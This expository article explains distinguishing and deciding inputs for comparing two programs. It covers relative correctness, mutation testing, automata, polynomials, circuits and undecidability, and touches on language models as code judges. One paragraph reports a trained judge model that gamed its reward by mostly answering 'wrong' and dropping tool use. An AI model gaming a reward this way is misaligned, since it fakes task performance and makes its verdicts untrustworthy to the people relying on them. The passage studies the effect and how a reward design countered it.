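# Distinguishing inputs: using one test case to decide which of two solutions is better

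## What is a distinguishing input?

A distinguishing input is a test case on which two programs for the same task behave differently. It is mainly used to choose between the programs. Two programs of several hundred lines each can be very hard to compare by reading, even for an expert, and the difference that matters may be in a single line. But if one program returns 7 on some input and the other returns 4, choosing between them may only require working out the correct answer for that input. A person can often do this by hand, without looking at either program.

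The idea has older roots in software testing. In differential testing, which *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes for C compilers, the tester runs several comparable programs on the same generated test and looks for cases where their results differ. In mutation testing, the tester makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and checks whether a set of tests can distinguish each altered copy from the original. *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations* (Baldwin and Sayward, 1979) remarks that the easiest way to show that two programs are not equivalent is to find an input on which their outputs differ.

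*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), a paper on generating programs automatically from examples, gives the simplest definition: an input *i* distinguishes programs *p*₁ and *p*₂ if *p*₁(*i*) ≠ *p*₂(*i*). *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) calls the same thing a "differentiating input". This definition mentions only the two programs and not the task they are meant to perform, so it can't be used to decide which program is better. Most of the related terms exist to bring the task into the definition.

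### A small task and three programs

Each of the three programs below is meant to take a non-empty list of integers and return the largest sum of a contiguous segment of one or more elements.

Program A is the usual linear scan. It goes through the list once from left to right and keeps two numbers: the largest sum of a segment that ends at the current element, and the best sum so far. At each element *x*, the first number becomes either *x* alone or *x* plus its old value, whichever is larger, and the second number rises if the first has overtaken it. Program A starts the best sum at 0. (That would be fine if the task allowed an empty segment, whose sum is 0. This task does not.)

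Program B returns the largest element or the sum of the whole list, whichever is larger. Program C returns the largest element.

The next input is [2, −5, 3, 4]. Its ten segments have the sums 2, −3, 0, 4, −5, −2, 2, 3, 7 and 4, so the right answer is 7, from the segment [3, 4]. In program A, the largest sums ending at each element are 2, −3, 3 and 7, so A returns 7. The largest element and the total are both 4, so B and C return 4.

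The segments of [−3, −1] have sums −3, −1 and −4, so the right answer is −1. Programs B and C both return −1. In program A, nothing exceeds the starting value of 0, so A returns 0, which is not the sum of any segment in the list.

The best segment of [3, 3, −1] is [3, 3], with sum 6. A returns 6. B compares the largest element, 3, with the total, 5, and returns 5. C returns 3.

On the last input, the empty list, A returns 0 because there are no elements to scan. B and C try to find the largest element and, in a language like Python, stop with an error. The task only covers non-empty lists, so there is no right answer to compare these results with.

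| Input | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, −5, 3, 4] | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| [−3, −1] | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| [3, 3, −1] | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| [ ] | none (outside the task) | 0 | error | error |

### Correct sets, counterexamples and deciding inputs

The solutions being compared, A, B and C, are called *candidates*. A task's *specification* defines the allowed inputs and the acceptable outputs for each. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) treats a specification as a set *R* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is an acceptable output for input *x*. An input that appears in no pair is outside the specification, and a program is judged only on inputs inside it.

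The *correct set* of a program *P* is the set of allowed inputs on which *P* is correct, meaning every allowed input *x* for which the pair (*x*, *P*(*x*)) belongs to *R*. If *P* crashes or runs forever on *x*, there is no output and *x* is not in the set. Diallo and colleagues call the correct set the competence domain and rank programs by it.

We can describe the correct sets of the three programs above exactly. A is correct on every list with at least one element that is zero or positive. It fails on lists that contain only negative numbers, because the right answer is then negative and A never returns a negative number. B is correct when a single element or the whole list has the largest sum, and C is correct when a single element does.

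A *counterexample* to a candidate is an allowed input on which that candidate is wrong. A *distinguishing input* for two candidates is an allowed input on which they behave differently, whether or not either is right. A *deciding input* is a distinguishing input on which one candidate is correct and the other is not. Equivalently, it lies in exactly one of the two correct sets.

The list [2, −5, 3, 4] is a counterexample to both B and C, but it does not distinguish them, because both return 4. The same list is a deciding input for A and B. So calling an input "distinguishing" makes sense only if we say which two candidates it distinguishes.

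"Behave differently" usually means "return different outputs", but it also covers cases where only one program crashes or loops forever. In programming contests, a program can also fail by exceeding a time or memory limit. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to judge contest programs, counts both as failures. An input can therefore distinguish two programs that would return the same number if both had unlimited time.

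### The possible results on one input

Run two candidates on one input, and there are five things that can happen.

1. Both return the same output. They may both be right, as B and C are on [−3, −1], or both wrong, as B and C are on [2, −5, 3, 4]. Either way the input gives no help in choosing between them.

2. The outputs differ, and one is right and the other wrong. This is a deciding input. For A and B, [2, −5, 3, 4] favours A, while [−3, −1] favours B.

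3. The outputs differ and both are wrong. On [3, 3, −1] program B returns 5 and C returns 3, when the answer is 6. It is tempting to give B some credit for coming closer, but the specification has no notion of "closer": a sum is either the largest or it isn't.

4. The outputs differ and both are right. This cannot happen in the running task, since every list has just one largest sum. It can happen as soon as the task asks for the segment itself. On [4, −9, 4] one program might return the first element and another the last, and both would be correct.

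5. The input lies outside the specification. A returns 0 on the empty list and B crashes, which is a real difference between the two programs, but it has no bearing on which of them does this task better.

The fourth result is less unusual than it may look. As McKeeman points out, the C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree without either having a bug. Diallo and colleagues give an arithmetical example. The input is a positive whole number *x*, and the specification accepts any output of at least 3*x*². One program multiplies *x* by 13, the other by 19. At *x* = 2 the threshold is 12, and the outputs, 26 and 38, are both acceptable. At *x* = 5 the threshold is 75, the outputs are 65 and 95, and only the second program is right. At *x* = 7 the threshold is 147, and the outputs, 91 and 133, are both too low. The two programs give different outputs on every allowed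 input, but that difference alone doesn't show whether both, one or neither is right.

An input on which two programs behave differently therefore gives a judge a reason to prefer one of them only if it is a deciding input, and the outputs alone do not show whether it is. McKeeman calls a test with differing results "a candidate for a bug-exposing test". Deng and colleagues make the same point about code written by language models. A disagreement between two programs does not show which one is wrong, but if a program demonstrably fails on an allowed input, that supports rejecting it.

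The formal theory of program synthesis also separates finding a distinguishing input from deciding which program is right about it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a learner that searches for a correct program by querying an oracle, a source of reliable answers. To request a distinguishing input, the learner submits its current program and the examples so far. The oracle replies, if it can, with a second program that fits the same examples and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. To find out which program is right on that input, the learner needs a different query, which asks whether a particular input-output pair is correct. Jha and Seshia say that combining these queries is useful when no complete specification exists, or when checking a whole program against the specification would take too much computation.

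A difference between two outputs is enough to prove that at least one candidate is wrong only when the specification accepts exactly one output for each allowed input, as in the largest-sum task. Even then, the difference alone doesn't show which candidate is wrong.

### Checking a single case

To decide which of two solutions is better when their outputs differ, a judge has to know whether the specification allows the input and whether each output is acceptable. Programming contests have automated both checks, and the tools' names come from those contests.

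A *validator* is a program that decides whether an input is allowed. For the largest-sum task, it would check that the list is not empty and contains only integers. *Validators with testlib.h* (KAN, 2022) warns that even experienced problem setters make mistakes here, and gives the 2007 world final of the ACM ICPC, a university programming contest, as an example. The contest site Codeforces requires a validator for every problem.

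A *checker* is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. In the convention Codeforces describes, it reads the input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. If only one output is acceptable, the checker mostly just compares two numbers. If the task asks for a best segment, the checker has to confirm that the contestant's answer is a segment of the list and that its sum equals the best sum. Deng and colleagues built a test set from 39 problems of the USA Computing Olympiad, whose website had problem statements, test data and official solutions but no validators or checkers. Experienced competitive programmers wrote a validator for every problem, and the six problems with several acceptable outputs also needed their own checkers.

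A *reference solution* is a program that people trust to be correct and use to check other programs. For the largest-sum task, a slow program that adds up every segment would work well, because it is simple and leaves little to get wrong. People still need a reason to trust the reference solution. If it also started its best sum at 0, it would agree with A on [−3, −1], and the comparison would mark B wrong for giving the right answer.

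A *certificate* is evidence that a judge can check without repeating the search that found it. Someone might go through thousands of random lists before finding one where A fails. To check the result, the judge only needs to run A on [−3, −1] and look at three sums.

On a deciding input, checking that one solution is right can take more work than checking that the other is wrong. B is wrong on [2, −5, 3, 4] because the segment [3, 4] has a larger sum than B's answer of 4, and a judge can see this without knowing that the maximum is 7. To confirm that A is right, the judge has to rule out every larger sum, either by checking all ten segments or by finding an argument that covers them. Checking ten segments is easy, but a list of a thousand elements has 500,500, and a human judge would again have to trust a program. So a distinguishing input makes the judge's work easier mainly when it is small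 or when its right answer is obvious for some other reason.

This matters for judging the output of AI systems because a language model can write many candidate programs for one task, and a person or another model then has to pick one. With a deciding input, the judge checks one case instead of two whole programs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen base their method on this. They use a language model as the judge and show it the programs' outputs, because they consider choosing the better of two whole programs still hard for such models. If the task is to return the length of a string, the model gets the input "Banana" with the outputs 5 and 6 and picks the one that fits. Their example also includes a comparison between 5 and 4, where both outputs are wrong but the model still has to pick one.

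Asking for a checkable case also guards against guessing. Deng and colleagues tried rewarding their model only for a correct verdict on single programs, 85% of which were faulty. The model could score well by mostly answering "wrong". Its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per attempt to fewer than one, while its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The scheme they adopted gives 0.05 out of 1 for a correct rejection alone and 0.75 for an allowed input that breaks the program.

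## What does one distinguishing input prove about two solutions?

Program A is right on [2, −5, 3, 4] and program B is wrong, so B is not at least as good as A on every input. This doesn't prove that A is at least as good as B on every input, and here that claim is false, because B is right on [−3, −1] and A is wrong. To say exactly what a single case proves, we need a way to compare two programs that may both have bugs.

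### When is one faulty program better than another?

Ordinary correctness is all or nothing: a program is correct if it is right on every allowed input, and incorrect otherwise. A, B and C are all incorrect by this standard, so it can't rank them. *Relative correctness* can. *What is a fault?*, by Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2017), uses it to define a software fault, as any part of a program that has a replacement which would make the program better. *Mutation Subsumption as Relative Incorrectness* (2021) gives the definition in plain words: P′ is *more correct* than P, for a given specification, if P′ behaves correctly on every input on which P does. In other words, the correct set of P′ contains the correct set of P. If *R* is the specification and we treat each program as the set of its input-output pairs, the condition is

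dom(*R* ∩ *P*) ⊆ dom(*R* ∩ *P*′),

where "dom" picks out the inputs from a set of pairs.

The definition allows ties. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) uses "more correct" as short for "more correct or equally correct", so every program is more correct than itself. P′ is *strictly* more correct if it is also right on at least one input where P is wrong.

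*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) ranks ten small programs in this way. The input is a natural number *s*, and the specification accepts any output from *s*² to *s*³. The only acceptable output is 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1, while anything from 4 to 8 is acceptable on input 2. A program that always returns 1 is right only on input 1. A program that returns its input unchanged is right on 0 and 1, and a program that computes 2*s*³ − 3*s*² + 2 is right on 1 and 2. Both are strictly more correct than the program that always returns 1, but neither is more correct than the other, so the two are *incomparable*. The programs that compute *s*², *s*³ and the average of the two are at the top of the ranking. They return different outputs on every input above 1, but they are equally correct because all three are right on every input.

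Incomparable pairs also occur partway through ordinary repairs. *What is a fault?* gives the example of a program that should add up the array elements a[1] to a[N] but adds up a[0] to a[N−1] instead. The program is right exactly when a[0] equals a[N]. Correcting only the starting point makes it right exactly when a[N] is 0, and correcting only the end point makes it right exactly when a[0] is 0. Neither partial repair is more correct than the original.

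Suppose N is 2 and the array is [5, 1, 0]. The right answer is 1 + 0 = 1. The original returns 6, and the program with the corrected starting point returns 1. Anyone who had reported this bug would think it was fixed. But on [5, 1, 5] the right answer is 6, and the original returns 6 while the half-repaired program returns 1 again.

### A deciding input refutes one direction only

Let *x* be an input where A is right and B is wrong. The claim "B is at least as correct as A" means that B is right on every input where A is right. Since *x* is an exception, the claim is false.

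The claim "A is at least as correct as B" means that A is right on every input on which B is right. B is wrong on *x*, so the claim doesn't cover *x*, and *x* gives it no support. More inputs on which B is wrong wouldn't support it either. To test the claim, a judge needs inputs on which B is right.

The sets of inputs that programs A and B handle correctly may be equal, A's may strictly contain B's, B's may strictly contain A's, or neither may contain the other. If A is correct on an input where B is wrong, the sets are not equal and B's does not contain A's. Then either A is strictly more correct, meaning its set strictly contains B's, or the programs are incomparable, meaning neither set contains the other. A second input on which only B is correct proves that they are incomparable. If there are infinitely many allowed inputs, no finite number of test cases can prove that one program is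 strictly more correct without an argument that covers the remaining inputs.

Diallo and colleagues build this asymmetry into their tests of program repairs. To test whether a repaired program is more correct than the original, they use inputs on which the original was right, and the repair fails only if it is wrong on one of them. To show that the repair is strictly more correct, they also need a deciding input, on which the repair is right and the original is wrong.

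In one experiment, researchers took a correct program that writes a number as the difference of two squares and changed three of its arithmetic signs. They then used a tool to generate 48 variants of the faulty program, each with one operator replaced. None of the variants was correct, but two passed the test for being strictly more correct than the faulty program. Repeating the process twice from one of these two led back to the original correct program. None of the other's 48 variants improved on it, so a program can be more correct without being any easier to repair.

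In this experiment, the evidence is stronger for one part of "strictly more correct" than for the other. The deciding input proves that the variant is right on at least one input where the faulty program is wrong. The chosen tests only suggest that the variant broke nothing. Diallo and colleagues warn that a program can pass all of these tests without being more correct, because it may break inputs that the tests don't include.

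Whether a crash counts as being wrong also affects what an input proves. *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness*, by AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024), separates two standards. Under *total* correctness, the standard used so far, a crash or an endless run on an allowed input is a failure. Under *partial* correctness it is not, because the program never returned a wrong output. A program can then become "more partially correct" by crashing more often, so total correctness is the better standard for choosing a program to use.

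### Programs B and C need a proof as well as an input

On [1, 2], the right answer is 3. Program B returns the total, 3, but program C returns the largest element, 2, so C is not at least as correct as B.

To show that B is at least as correct as C, we have to consider every list. B's output is never smaller than C's, because B takes the larger of C's output and the sum of the whole list. B's output is also never larger than the right answer, because a single element and the whole list are both segments, and the right answer is the largest sum of any segment. So on every list

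C's output ≤ B's output ≤ the right answer.

When C is right on an input, the two ends are equal, so B must be right too. B is therefore right on every input where C is, and also on [1, 2], where C is wrong.

The input [1, 2] alone could not have proved this. A also returns 3 on [1, 2] and so beats C there, but A is not more correct than C, because C is right on [−3, −1] and A is wrong. A judge who saw only [1, 2] would have the same evidence for A over C as for B over C.

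Such proofs are also possible for less tidy programs. In *What is a fault?*, Diallo and colleagues repaired a loop from a financial application. They used *invariant relations*, which connect the values of the variables at one pass through the loop with their values at any later pass. A tool found fourteen of these relations, and five were incompatible with the specification, meaning that no loop with such a relation could be correct. Diallo and colleagues changed a plus sign to a multiplication sign in one statement, which turned an incompatible relation into a compatible one and kept the relations that were already compatible. They proved that such a change makes the loop strictly more correct.

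They then ran the new loop on random inputs. It failed an ordinary correctness test on the third input, but when they tested whether it was more correct than the old loop, it ran on more than 800,000 inputs without a failure. The early failure shows that the new loop still has a bug, but it is no evidence against the ranking. The 800,000 successes support the ranking less than they appear to, because this test also counts a success whenever the old loop is wrong. The proof supports the ranking better than the tests do. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Relative correctness*, call the approach "debugging without testing". They argue that it could make proofs much more widely useful, since far more programs in use are incorrect than correct.

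### When one candidate is known to be correct

One deciding input settles the choice if the judge already knows that one of the two candidates is fully correct. Let program D be program A with its bug fixed, so that it initializes the best sum to the first element instead of 0. The judge gets A and D without labels and knows that one of them is correct. On [−3, −1], one program returns 0 and the other returns −1. No segment of the list sums to 0, so the program that returned 0 is wrong and the other must be correct.

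The judge has looked at one list of two numbers and now knows that this program is right on every list. Almost all of that knowledge comes from the premise that one candidate is correct, and the input only shows which one.

Assuming that one of the two programs is correct also makes useful inputs easier to recognise. If the specification accepts only one output for each input, any allowed input on which the programs return different outputs is a deciding input, because the correct program returns the accepted output and the other program must be wrong.

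The conclusion also reaches beyond the two candidates. Diallo and colleagues prove that a program is correct if and only if it is more correct than every possible program for the same specification. Once the judge has identified D, there is no need to compare it with B, C or anything that someone might write later. (Another program may of course be faster or easier to read.)

Knowing only that *some* candidate in a larger pool is correct helps much less. Suppose the pool contains A, B, C and D, and the list [2, −5, 3, 4] eliminates B and C. A did better than B on this input, but the correct program could still be A or D, so the judge needs another input, such as [−3, −1], to eliminate A. In general, the judge can use the premise to identify the correct program only after eliminating every other candidate.

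Without the premise, eliminating the other solutions never proves that the remaining one is correct. If the pool contains only A, B and C, the list [2, −5, 3, 4] eliminates B and C, but A is wrong on every list of negative numbers. A's success on [2, −5, 3, 4] shows only that it is right on that list. B's failure is no further evidence for A, because a mistake in B doesn't affect whether A has one.

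### How relative correctness is linked to reliability

People often care more about how frequently a program is wrong than about whether it is ever wrong. Diallo and colleagues define the *reliability* of a program as the probability that it is right on an allowed input chosen at random. Reliability depends on the probability distribution of inputs, which should reflect how people will use the program.

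P′ is more correct than P if and only if P′ is at least as reliable as P under every distribution of inputs. If P′ is right on every input where P is right, then a random input is at least as likely to be one that P′ gets right. Conversely, if P′ is not more correct than P, there is an input on which P is right and P′ is wrong. Under the distribution that always chooses this input, P has reliability 1 and P′ has reliability 0, so P′ is not at least as reliable as P under every distribution.

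The input in this proof is a deciding input, so finding one that favours A over B proves that A is more reliable than B for at least one pattern of use, though possibly a very strange one. Such an input usually doesn't show which program is more reliable in practice. If it comes up with probability *p*, A's reliability is at least *p* and B's is at most 1 − *p*. The probability *p* must be greater than one half for these bounds alone to prove that A is more reliable.

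The three largest-sum programs show how much the distribution matters. Take all lists made up only of 1s and −1s and count the lists on which each program is right:

| Length of list | Number of lists | A right | B right | C right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If every list of a given length is equally likely, B is more reliable than A on lists of length 2 and less reliable on lists of length 3. B does better than C in both rows. The proof above shows that C can never be more reliable than B, whatever lists people use. It does not rank A and B, which requires some further principle, such as a choice of distribution.

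Even when one program is strictly more correct than another, the improvement may be small. Benabdelali and colleagues wrote a series of programs for breaking text into lines, each more correct than the one before, and estimated their reliability on 3,000 random inputs. Adding a step that removes existing line breaks raised reliability from 0.0873 to 0.1023, while adding one that inserts new line breaks raised it to 0.8990. One deciding input would have shown that either step improved the program, but not which step improved it more.

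### Being more correct for every specification

Relative correctness also depends on the specification. If the largest-sum task allowed an empty segment, A would be correct on every list, and [−3, −1] would favour A instead of B.

An older relation between programs, *refinement*, does not depend on what the task asks for. For programs that always behave the same way on the same input, P′ refines P if P′ returns P's output wherever P returns one. P′ may also return an output where P crashes or runs forever. (Compilers use a version that leaves P′ free wherever the behaviour of P is undefined.)

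Diallo and colleagues prove that P′ refines P if and only if P′ is more correct than P for every specification. If P′ refines P, it returns the same acceptable output as P wherever P is correct, under any specification. For the converse, they use P itself as the specification, so the only acceptable output on each input is the one P returns. P is then correct on every input where it returns an output. If P′ is more correct for this specification too, it must return the same outputs on those inputs, so it refines P.

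Even when the right answer is unknown, a distinguishing input rules out refinement in at least one direction. If the two programs return different outputs on it, neither refines the other. If only one returns an output, the program that fails to return does not refine the one that returns, but the one that returns may still refine the one that fails. These conclusions don't require a specification, but they don't show which program is better at the task.

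Refinement is usually too strict a test for that purpose. Diallo and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires *x* to end up holding the sum of two natural numbers *x* and *y*. One program repeatedly adds 1 to *x* and subtracts 1 from *y* until *y* is 0. Another sets *x* to *x* + *y*. Both are correct, but the second does not refine the first, because it leaves *y* unchanged instead of setting it to 0. The specification doesn't require *y* to be 0, so this difference is no reason to prefer the first program.

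### Programs that can return several outputs

The results above assume that a program always returns the same output on the same input. In *Relational mathematics for relative correctness*, Desharnais, Diallo and colleagues extend the definition to programs whose output on the same input can vary. The correct set of such a program contains the allowed inputs on which at least one of its possible outputs is acceptable. For P′ to be more correct than P, its correct set must contain P's, and on every input in P's correct set, any wrong output that P′ can return must be one that P can also return.

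Diallo and colleagues illustrate this with a specification that accepts 1, 2 or 3 on the input 2. On that input, P may return 0 or 1, and P′ may return 0 or 3. Each can return a correct output, and the only wrong output either can return is 0. In their example, P′ is more correct than P overall.

If a judge runs each program once on this input, P may return 1, which is right, and P′ may return 0, which is wrong, even though P′ is more correct. To refute the claim that P′ is more correct, the judge would have to know that P′ has no acceptable output on this input, or that P′ can return a wrong output that P cannot. Both require knowing every output that one of the programs could return, and a single run shows only one.

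## When does a distinguishing input exist, and how hard is it to find?

By definition, two candidates have a distinguishing input exactly when they behave differently on at least one allowed input. But some pairs of programs differ only on inputs too long for anyone to write down, and others differ on a short input that no known method could find in a lifetime.

Whether a distinguishing input exists depends on the task as well as on the programs. Program A and its corrected version, program D, differ only on lists whose elements are all negative. If the largest-sum task covered only lists that contain a positive number, A and D would have no distinguishing input, and A would have no bug. Program B agrees with D on every list of one or two elements, because the only segments of such a list are its single elements and the whole list. B and D can differ on lists of three or more elements, such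 as [3, 3, −1].

A deciding input exists only if the two correct sets also differ, so there is none for two programs that are always right, such as Benabdelali and colleagues' programs for *s*² and *s*³.

### Equivalent mutants

Mutation testing regularly produces pairs of programs that no input can distinguish. Suppose program D updates its best sum to the current sum when "current sum > best sum", and a mutation tool changes ">" to "≥". The altered copy also updates the best sum when the two sums are equal, but this replaces it with the same number. No input list makes the two programs' outputs differ, so the copy is an *equivalent mutant*.

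In a survey of ways to measure how thorough a set of tests is, Zhu et al. (1997) explain why such mutants are a nuisance. A mutant "dies" when a test distinguishes it from the original. If it survives, the tests may be too weak or the mutant may be equivalent to the original, and the test results don't show which. The usual score for a set of tests is *D*/(*M* − *E*), where *D* is the number of dead mutants, *M* the total number of mutants and *E* the number of equivalent ones. If the tests kill 80 of 100 mutants and 9 of the 20 survivors are equivalent, the score is 80/91, or 88%. A tester who overlooked the equivalent mutants would calculate 80% and might spend hours looking for distinguishing inputs that don't exist.

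Zhu et al. cite experiments from 1993 in which 8.8% of mutants were equivalent on average, and they suggest that having people examine the surviving mutants may be a major part of the work the method requires. Software can recognise some equivalent mutants, for example by applying the rules compilers use to make a program faster without changing what it does. But no software can recognise them all, for a reason explained below that applies to programs in general.

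### Programs that a single input can separate

A distinguishing input is easy to find when the programs are so restricted that one well-chosen input tells them apart. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) consider Lisp programs that can only take a nested structure apart and join some of the pieces together. One such program might turn a list of three items into its first and third items, and another might turn it into its third and second. Both return [5, 5] when given [5, 5, 5], but [a, b, c] distinguishes them because the first returns [a, c] and the second returns [c, b].

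Because every item in [a, b, c] has its own label, the output shows where each piece came from. Budd and colleagues prove that if two of these programs return the same output on one input with distinct labels, they agree on every input where both return something. The theorem excludes programs that join two pieces that were already adjacent in the input. The programs have no conditions or loops, so they can't differ only in a rarely used branch.

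### Finite automata

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a word one letter at a time, moving to a new state with each letter, and accepts the word if it ends in a state marked as accepting. If two automata with *m* and *n* states accept different sets of words, some word of length at most *m* + *n* − 2 is accepted by only one of them. According to *Remarks on separating words* (2011), this is the best possible bound.

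The shortest distinguishing word can be as long as the bound permits, as with these two automata over the single letter *a*. The first has two states, which track whether the word's length is even or odd, and accepts words of odd length. The second has three states, which track the remainder when the length is divided by 3, and accepts words with remainder 1. The bound is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. Both automata reject the empty word, accept *a* and reject *aa*, but the first accepts *aaa* and the second rejects it.

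We can find this word without trying words one by one by pooling all five states and sorting them into groups. Two states belong to the same group at length *k* if no word of length *k* or less leads from one of them to acceptance and from the other to rejection. At length 0, this only separates accepting states from the rest. At each later length, two states in a group are separated if some letter takes them to states that were in different groups at the previous length.

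| Words up to length | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {odd, 1}, {even, 0, 2} |
| 1 | {odd, 1}, {even, 0}, {2} |
| 2 | {odd}, {1}, {even, 0}, {2} |
| 3 | {odd}, {1}, {even}, {0}, {2} |

The automata start in "even" and 0, which separate at length 3.

The bound follows from the same procedure. If one round splits no group, the next round starts with the same groups, so no later round will split a group either. Every round before that point adds at least one group. The number of groups starts at two and can't exceed *m* + *n*, so at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds can split a group. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the bound this way, first for two states of one automaton and then for two automata placed side by side.

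*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) compares the grouping method with checking every word up to a cruder length limit, the square of the number of states, and calls the second method "a terrible algorithm". For two automata with 100 states each and a two-letter alphabet, even the sharper limit leaves more than 2¹⁹⁸ words to check. The grouping method needs at most 198 rounds, each covering 200 states and two letters.

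This efficiency comes from having the full description of both automata. If a judge can run one of them but not inspect it, and knows only that it has at most *k* more states than the other, the standard sets of test words grow exponentially with *k*.

### Polynomials

A program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies its inputs computes a polynomial. The difference between the outputs of two such programs is also a polynomial, and the programs agree exactly where this difference is zero.

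The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits how often that can happen. Let *d* be the degree of the difference, meaning the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, and suppose it is not the zero polynomial. If we choose the value of each variable independently and uniformly at random from a finite set *S* of numbers, the probability that the difference is zero is at most

*d* / |*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of elements in *S*.

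For example, suppose one program returns (*x* + *y*)³ and the other returns *x*³ + *y*³. Their outputs differ by 3*xy*(*x* + *y*), which has degree 3 and is zero when *x* = 0, *y* = 0 or *y* = −*x*. If we choose *x* and *y* from the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5, this happens for 31 of the 121 pairs, or 25.6%. The lemma's bound is 3/11, or 27.3%. If we choose from 3,000 numbers instead, a random pair fails to distinguish the programs with probability at most one in a thousand, and two independent pairs both fail with probability at most one in a million.

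With one variable, the lemma restates the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. With more variables, we can write the polynomial in powers of one of them, say *x*, and let *k* be the highest power that appears. The coefficient of *x*^*k* is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most *d* − *k*, so by induction it vanishes with probability at most (*d* − *k*)/|*S*|. If it doesn't vanish, we are left with a polynomial of degree *k* in *x* alone, which is zero with probability at most *k*/|*S*|. The two probabilities add up to at most *d*/|*S*|.

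Two polynomials in one variable, each of degree *d* or less, are identical if they agree on *d* + 1 different inputs, because their difference has at most *d* roots unless it is zero everywhere. So *d* + 1 tests are enough to distinguish any two of these polynomials, even though there are infinitely many. But the judge has to know beforehand that both programs compute such polynomials. A program with the extra line "if *x* = 731, return 0" doesn't compute one, and random inputs would probably miss the difference.

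The lemma is also useless when each variable can take only a few values. For example, the polynomials *x*² and *x* are different but agree at 0 and 1. Their difference has degree 2, so if *x* is chosen from only these two values, the bound on the probability of agreement is 2/2 = 1.

### Boolean circuits

A *Boolean circuit* takes *n* bits, combines them with operations such as AND, OR and NOT, and returns one bit. A distinguishing input for two circuits is only *n* bits long, but it can be hard to find because there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. When *n* is 100, a computer that checked a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

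There is strong reason to think that no method avoids this kind of growth for every pair of circuits. Take any logical formula and compare it with a circuit that always returns "false". An input distinguishes the two exactly when it makes the formula true. The formula

(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)

is true only when *x* and *y* are both true, so that is the one distinguishing input. If we add "and (not *x* or not *y*)", nothing makes the formula true, and it is equivalent to "false". A method for finding differences between circuits would therefore also solve the *satisfiability problem*, which asks whether some assignment of values makes a formula true.

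Satisfiability is the standard example of an *NP-complete* problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a judge can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Deciding whether two circuits differ is in NP, because a distinguishing input is a certificate that the judge can check by running both circuits on it. The problem is also NP-complete, because satisfiability is a special case of it.

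Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is the opposite problem, and it is *coNP-complete*. A "no" answer always has a short certificate, namely an *n*-bit input on which the circuits differ. No comparably short certificate is known for "yes" answers in general.

Finding a distinguishing input is not much harder than learning that one exists. Suppose we have a method that only determines whether two circuits differ on some input, and it shows that they do. We can then fix the first input bit to 0 and check whether the circuits still differ. If they don't, we fix it to 1 instead. Repeating this for each remaining bit, while keeping the earlier bits fixed, produces a distinguishing input after *n* more checks, where *n* is the number of input bits.

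NP-completeness describes the hardest pairs of circuits, and practical search tools handle many large circuits quickly. But cryptography relies on pairs that seem to be hard almost always. For example, someone can choose a secret input *x*, apply a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publish the result *y*. One circuit returns "true" only on inputs that the function turns into *y*, and another always returns "false". The secret *x* distinguishes the two circuits, and anyone given *x* can check this quickly, but no known efficient search finds it.

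*Differing-inputs obfuscation*, which Barak and colleagues proposed in 2001, relies on the gap between a distinguishing input existing and anyone being able to find it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but its code reveals as little as possible. Under this proposal, anyone who can efficiently tell the obfuscated versions of two programs apart can also efficiently find an input on which the programs differ. If nobody can efficiently find such an input, then nobody can efficiently tell the two versions apart, even if the programs are not equivalent.

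Boyle, Chung and Pass (2014), in *On Extractability Obfuscation*, prove that for circuits that differ on few inputs, this guarantee already follows from a weaker kind of obfuscation, which only promises to hide the difference between circuits that agree on every input. If two circuits differ on one unknown input, a hybrid that copies one circuit on the first half of all inputs and the other on the second half must be equivalent to one of the originals. An attacker who can tell the obfuscated originals apart can therefore distinguish the obfuscated hybrid from only one of them, which shows which half contains the differing input. Repeating this step *n* times determines all *n* bits of that input. The proof extends to polynomially many differing inputs. With many more, it may be that no single input accounts for a noticeable part of the attacker's advantage, and Boyle and colleagues leave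 that case open.

### Programs in general

Most programs accept inputs of any length, so a judge cannot check them all. If both programs always halt, the judge can run them on one input after another, shortest first, and stop when the outputs differ. This search finds a difference if one exists. If the programs are equivalent, the search runs forever, so the judge can never conclude from it that they are equivalent.

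No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether a distinguishing input exists. Take any program *Q* that needs no input. Let *T* be a program that takes a number *n*, runs *Q* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *Q* has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let *Z* be a program that always returns 0. Both *T* and *Z* always halt. If *Q* finishes at some step, *T* and *Z* differ from that number onwards, and if *Q* runs forever, they are equivalent. A method for deciding equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936, so equivalence is *undecidable*.

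Programs in general therefore have no counterpart to the bound *m* + *n* − 2. If we could calculate from the code of two programs how far to search before any difference must appear, we could decide whether they are equivalent by checking every input up to that limit.

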